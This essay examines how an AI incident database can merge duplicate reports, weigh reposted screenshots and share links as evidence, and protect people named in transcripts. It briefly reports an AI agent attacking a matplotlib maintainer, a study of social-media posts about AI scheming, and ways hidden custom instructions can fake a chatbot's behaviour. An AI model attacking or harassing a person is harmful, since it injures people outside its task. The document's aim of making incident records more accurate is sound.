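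The editor should also check groups of every size to find false merges. If the database publishes trends, the editor should measure the error rate separately for early and late months. A constant error rate of 10% would leave the trend almost unchanged, but if the errors were all missed merges, a rise from 2% to 20% would exaggerate the increase by over a fifth.

### How an editor should use the scores

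An editor can't tell from a program's output which of its suggestions are wrong, even if its error rate is low. The AI Incident Database already has a rule for this, under the heading "Similarity is not identity". Atherton and McGregor wrote it for entities, such as companies and people, and call the merge tool's list of similar names "a review queue, not a judgment that the records are identical". A high score might come from two spellings of one company's name, but it might also come from a parent company and its subsidiary, or a company and its product.

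The rule would also suit incidents, because reports can look alike without describing the same event. A high score is a reason to merge two reports only if they do describe the same event. It could also connect the coat with the boots, a customer's complaint with a stranger's attempt to reproduce it, or a disinformation campaign with one of its episodes.

An editor can judge a suggestion much faster if the program shows its reasons. For the boots report, a message such as "82% match with the coat incident" would be almost useless. A better suggestion would set out the evidence on both sides:

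| | Boots report compared with the coat incident |
|---|---|
| Reasons to match | Same shop, same chatbot, same false promise of 60 days |
| Reasons to separate | Different customer, different item, £70 instead of £90, a week later |
| Suggestion | Possible variant |

The editor can check each of these details in the reports. Atherton and McGregor similarly require editors to open the source, compare the text and verify every important field in all AI-assisted editing. They also expect editors to search the database themselves before concluding that an event is missing, so a program's failure to find a match is not enough to establish that.

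Automatic merging could be reasonable when two reports have the same web address, because they are the same source. In most other cases, a person should confirm the merge, even when the screenshots are identical.

The database's entity tool would be a poor model for undoing merges. Editors can't reverse a merge through the ordinary interface, and according to the guide, anyone who discovers a bad one should stop editing, because the repair may require recovering data from the database itself. Incident merges should be easy to undo because mistakes are likely when the evidence is often a cropped picture and a joke.

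An incident database could save each link between a report and an incident separately, with its reason, its date and the name of the editor who approved it. An editor could then remove a mistaken link and see at once which reports separated. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience followed chains of matches using union-find, a method that records which group a post is in but not every match that put it there. To undo a mistake, the program has to rebuild the groups from the list of matches, leaving out the wrong one.

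When two incident records turn out to describe one event, the retired record's number should redirect to the surviving record so that old citations still work. The AI Incident Database's guide already provides for such redirects. The original records should remain available in case a later report shows that the merge was wrong.

The database should also save decisions not to merge. If an editor had recorded that the December app deletion and the January bookmark deletion were different events, the program could have raised a warning when a later post would have joined them.

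## What repeated reports add as evidence

If 49 of the 50 posts in an incident record are reposts of one customer's screenshot, they all depend on that customer's honesty, so the number of posts is weaker evidence that the incident happened than it may seem. Two people who had separate conversations with the chatbot are two sources, even if they wrote only one post each.

### Why copies don't add up

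Suppose that before seeing A, the coat screenshot, an editor thinks it equally likely that the shop's chatbot does or doesn't make this false promise, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that such a screenshot is four times as likely to appear if the chatbot makes the promise as if it doesn't. After seeing A, the editor multiplies the odds by four to get 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

Three strangers then repost the screenshot. They would have reposted a good forgery just as readily, so the probability should stay at 80%. If the editor counted each repost as new evidence as strong as the original report, the odds would wrongly rise to 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 to 1, or 99.6%.

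E is different because it is the boots customer's screenshot of his own conversation. If he had never seen A, the editor can multiply the odds by four again, which gives 16 to 1, or 94%. If A's popularity might have given him the idea for a hoax, his screenshot is weaker evidence. With a factor of 1.5, the odds would be only 6 to 1, or 86%. In both cases, E supports only the claim that the chatbot makes such promises, not the claim that the shop refused the first customer's refund.

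Duplicates in a bug tracker are more often independent, though not always. *Duplicate Bug Reports Considered Harmful . . . Really?* (Bettenburg, Premraj and colleagues, 2008) gives two extreme cases from Eclipse. Over almost 900 days, 33 people reported the same memory error, whereas one user, probably a tester, filed 40 reports of another bug within a minute. Counting people instead of reports would distinguish these cases, because someone who files a bug has usually run into it. This doesn't work on social media, where most people who post a screenshot never saw the original conversation. For example, the 112 posts about Summer Yue's emails all concerned one inbox, however many people wrote them.

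An editor therefore has to ask how each author knows what happened. The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer is a good example of corroboration. Only six posts in the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues described it, but the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, published his own account, and the agent's owner later released its system prompt (its standing instructions). The owner had little reason to support Shambaugh's complaint if it was false. The prompt didn't explicitly ask for such behaviour, but it is weaker evidence on that point, because the owner benefits from appearing not to have asked for it.

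### How a screenshot can mislead

Someone can edit the page before capturing it, or crop out an earlier message that told the chatbot to play a role or repeat a sentence. A complete and genuine screenshot can also come with a false story, for example if F's author claimed to have lost £90.

Other copies can sometimes expose the deception. A longer screenshot or a share link may show the missing instruction. If two copies match except that one promises 60 days and the other 6, either the software misread a character or somebody changed it. A program should show an editor that difference, not only report a 99% match. No copy of the conversation can expose a false story about what happened afterwards, so the editor would need other evidence, such as a receipt or a reply from the shop.

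Faked screenshots spread widely in May 2024, after Google introduced AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. Some of the viral mistakes were real, but Google wrote in its blog post *AI Overviews* that people had also shared "a very large number of faked screenshots". Quartz quotes Google's Liz Reid, who wrote that dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression "never appeared".

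The same Quartz article says AI Overviews suggested a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. Reid's denial seems to cover that answer. If she was right, the article presents a forgery as fact shortly before quoting her, and an editor who took it as independent confirmation of the screenshot would have been misled.

The correction also changed as others repeated it. According to The Decoder's *Google admits flaws in its "AI overviews"*, Google said that most of the shared screenshots were fake, but Google's own phrase was "a very large number", which could mean fewer than half.

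Google had an interest in blaming forgers, and outsiders could not check its records. Reid encouraged people who saw the screenshots to run the searches themselves. This is worth doing, but one normal answer is weak evidence that a screenshot is fake, especially if Google has since fixed the problem. An incident record should therefore attribute the denial to Google rather than state as fact that the screenshot is fake. Chatbot companies have issued similar denials. For example, BleepingComputer reported that Anthropic had denied a viral claim on X that it had banned a Claude user and reported them to the authorities.

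### Safeguards against false reports

Shaffer Shane and colleagues identify four ways in which a post about AI scheming could mislead them, and their instructions to the language model address each one:

- **The transcript is fake.** The model filters out promotions, scams, memes and jokes, and judges whether the evidence is plausible.
- **The user exaggerates or lies about the context.** The model lowers the score if the context is unclear or the user's own prompt could explain the behaviour.
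- **The AI made an ordinary mistake.** The model assumes a mistake when in doubt.
- **The behaviour occurred in an experiment.** The model labels experiments so that the researchers can exclude them, though they acknowledge that it doesn't always recognise them.

These rules should remove many weak reports, but they don't establish where a screenshot came from, and a competent forger will make a conversation look plausible. The comparison with human reviewers on 52 posts doesn't establish this either, because the reviewers scored the same posts and pictures as the model, and both could give a convincing fake a high score.

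A post can also count as an incident despite partial evidence or "some credibility concerns". Such a post can score 5, the lowest score that counted, and 516 of the 698 incidents scored 5. At 7, either a share link or a detailed screenshot counts as strong, verifiable evidence, although a screenshot is much easier to fake.

Filtering out jokes can also remove reports of real incidents. B, the cropped repost, has a joke for a caption but shows a real conversation. If the search had missed A, the model might have discarded the only post about the coat.

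The researchers accept that their data probably still includes some false reports, and suggest contacting the person who posted when the stakes justify it. They compare their data to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected reactions to medicines. Officials can't verify every report, but a sudden increase may justify an investigation. An increase in unverified reports is a reasonable basis for an early warning, but an incident record about one customer and one shop needs stronger evidence.

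### What a share link proves

Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that share links "cannot be doctored or faked". This is largely true of the text on the shared page, because the provider hosts the page, and the help pages from OpenAI and Anthropic describe how to update or remove it but not how to rewrite the chatbot's answers. An editor should still open the link and check the domain, because a picture of a shared page can be faked like any other screenshot.

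However, a genuine page can mislead by leaving out the user's custom instructions. These apply to every ChatGPT chat, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* states that people who open a shared link don't see them. Someone could use them to tell ChatGPT to approve every refund, then ask an innocent question and share the result. Readers would wrongly think that ChatGPT had promised the refund unprompted.

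OpenAI also lets users share a single answer. Like a selectively cropped screenshot, the shared page can leave out an earlier message that asked for a made-up policy.

Claude's shared pages have different gaps. Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats* says that a page includes all messages sent before sharing and any artifacts, such as documents Claude created. Anthropic leaves out files the user attached, which might contain the false policy or an instruction to repeat it. Aident's *Claude Shared Chats on Google?*, a software company's blog post, adds that the pages omit the raw data from some tool calls, which an editor might need to trace an AI agent's mistake.

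A share link is good evidence that the chatbot wrote the words, but not of why it wrote them. It also doesn't verify what the user told the chatbot, such as a customer's claim that her coat cost £90.

An editor may also be unable to open the link. OpenAI limits links from company and university workspaces to members of the same workspace. On a personal account, the link stops working if the user deletes it, the conversation or the account. Claude users can turn off a link at any time. By contrast, Mistral AI's *How do I share a conversation from Le Chat* says that users of its chatbot cannot revoke access to a shared chat "at the moment".

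A dead link is not a sign of forgery, since the user may have taken the page down after noticing a private detail on it. If the editor has to rely on a saved copy, one from an independent web archive is better evidence than the editor's own, because readers don't have to trust that the editor left it unchanged.

### What duplicate bug reports add

Developers often close a duplicate and ignore what it contains. Bettenburg and colleagues argued that developers should instead merge its information into the master report. In an earlier survey by the same group, most developers had come across duplicates, but few considered them a serious problem. One user complained that their exceptionally detailed report was closed as a duplicate of a worse one.

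To measure how much information developers were losing, the researchers examined Eclipse reports from October 2001 to December 2007. They found 16,511 master reports with 27,838 duplicates and counted what each master contained before and after adding its duplicates. The table shows some of the averages.

| Information per bug | Master report only | With duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| People who reported it | 1.00 | 2.41 |
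| Operating systems | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| Software versions | 0.93 | 1.41 |
| Different screenshots | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| All stack traces | 0.50 | 1.42 |
| Different stack traces | 0.24 | 0.53 |

The last row counts traces as different if the error or any of the top five frames differed. Duplicates added 0.92 traces per bug, but only 0.28 of these were new by that standard, so about 70% repeated what developers already had. The other 30% could help developers find the fault, for example by showing another route to the same crash.

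The screenshot figures are less reliable because the researchers treated two pictures as different if their filenames or file sizes differed, so a cropped copy would usually count as new. Even after merging, there was fewer than one screenshot for every three bugs, so the study offers little information about reports whose main evidence is a picture.

In a second experiment, a program learned from past reports to predict which developer should fix a new bug. When it learned from master reports alone, its top five suggestions included the right developer 50.8% of the time. Adding the duplicates raised this to 56.0%. The extra reports nearly tripled the training data, from 8,623 to 23,990, which may explain much of the gain. Another type of program improved less, from 47.6% to 49.9%.

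This is good evidence that duplicates contain new details, but not that those details speed up repairs. Bettenburg and colleagues did not measure repair times, and they note that extra information might distract a developer. They also counted attachments without checking whether any were out of date.

Duplicates also take time to process. *Duplicate Bug Reports Considered Harmful . . . Really?* quotes Alan Page, a testing director at Microsoft, who argued that experienced staff can often recognise a duplicate within minutes. But *The bug report duplication problem*, a later study of private and open-source projects, found that analysing a report took more than 20 minutes in some cases and that duplicates wasted considerable time. It measured the effort spent on duplicates, so it doesn't replicate the earlier paper's test of what they add. Both points favour a tool that finds duplicates quickly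 and shows the editor only what is new.

### What a merge should keep

No single report about the coat contains everything an editor needs. C has the fullest conversation, A describes the shop's refusal, and D has the shop's statement. B adds little at first, but if the customer deletes A, B may become the earliest surviving copy. A link to F could still help developers, although F contains nothing about the coat.

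Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose one post to represent each incident, either the highest-scoring post or the original first-person account. One post per incident is enough for counting, but a permanent record should also keep the other useful reports, along with documents such as the matplotlib agent's system prompt.

Each report should keep its own text, author, date and address, because merging reports into one summary would hide where they disagree. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to paraphrase or improve a source. If a source is hard to convert into clean text, they recommend keeping the original file so that another editor can check the result. For a screenshot, that means saving the picture as well as the words a program extracted from it.

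The record should also show which reports depend on which. If someone proves that A is a forgery, B is worthless as evidence of the promise, and so is D if its journalist relied on A. C and E could still count as evidence, because C comes from the provider and E from another customer. If the record doesn't show these dependencies, an editor might think several reports still support the story and leave the record unchanged. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to pause or revise a record when later reporting undermines its central claim. If nothing else supports the involvement of AI, editors may need to reclassify or remove the record.

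Company replies need checking too. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released part of the source code for Claude Code, its programming agent. A post on X included an apparent screenshot of a Claude blog entry, cut off mid-sentence, that suggested the leak was an April Fools' joke. Lead Stories' *Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code* (2026) found that the entry appeared to be fake, and Anthropic confirmed that the leak was real. An editor who accepted the screenshot as the company's reply would have dismissed a real event, so it is better to get replies from the company's website or ask the company directly.

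### Choosing the baseline source

Atherton and McGregor rank the possible baseline sources for a new incident as follows:

1. A public document that directly establishes the event, such as a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company disclosure.
2. An independent report with clear sourcing, enough detail and a stable public address.
3. A specialist or local source with facts that are unavailable elsewhere.
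4. A first-hand social media post, if it is the only direct evidence and the editor can preserve or corroborate it.

When two sources are equally good, the guide prefers the earlier one without a paywall. It also advises avoiding untraceable screenshots and reposts when possible. This is sensible, because an editor who can't trace a screenshot can't ask its author for the missing messages or tell whether it has the same origin as another report.

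The first bug report filed does not always become the master report either. Bettenburg and colleagues found that about 31% of Eclipse's master reports were newer than at least one of their duplicates.

The ranking does not cover share links. C is the best source for the chatbot's words, but it can't prove the later refusal in the shop, so it works better as support for D, the likely baseline.

An article should rank second only if the journalist did some independent checking. If D just reproduced A and described it as fact, it would add no evidence that the promise was real. Atherton and McGregor advise against rewrites that contain no new reporting, and they ask editors to consider how close each source was to the event and how open it is about where its facts came from.

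### Protecting the people in a transcript

The fullest transcript is often the best evidence, but it may also contain the most private information. A user may mention an illness, or the chatbot may reveal a stranger's address. Anthropic warns that a shared Claude chat can show figures from the user's linked financial accounts. Shared pages may also reach more people than users expect. According to Aident, Claude users discovered in July 2026 that some shared pages were appearing in Google's search results.

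Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed usernames, display names and account numbers before anyone reviewed the posts. They also used only language models that do not keep inputs for training. These steps protect the people who posted, but not someone whose name is visible inside a screenshot. Removing account names also makes it harder to notice when one person wrote two apparently independent reports. A database could replace each account name with a random code, so editors could still see when two posts came from the same account.

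The AI Incident Database usually describes harmed people by group, such as "elderly scam victims", unless naming them materially improves the record. Public versions of screenshots could follow the same principle by hiding names and addresses but showing the question and the chatbot's answer.

Another option is to delete the picture and keep only its hash. An editor could still use the hash to match a picture supplied later, but nobody could use it to read the conversation, look for a cropped instruction or compare the wording with a fuller transcript. If no other copy of the picture survived, that evidence would be lost.

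For a serious or disputed incident, it seems better to keep the original picture, restrict access to it, and set a date to review whether to delete it. If an affected person asks for its removal sooner, the editor could delete it but keep a short note of what it showed and how they checked it. Later readers would have to trust that note, so a second editor should compare it with the picture before deletion.
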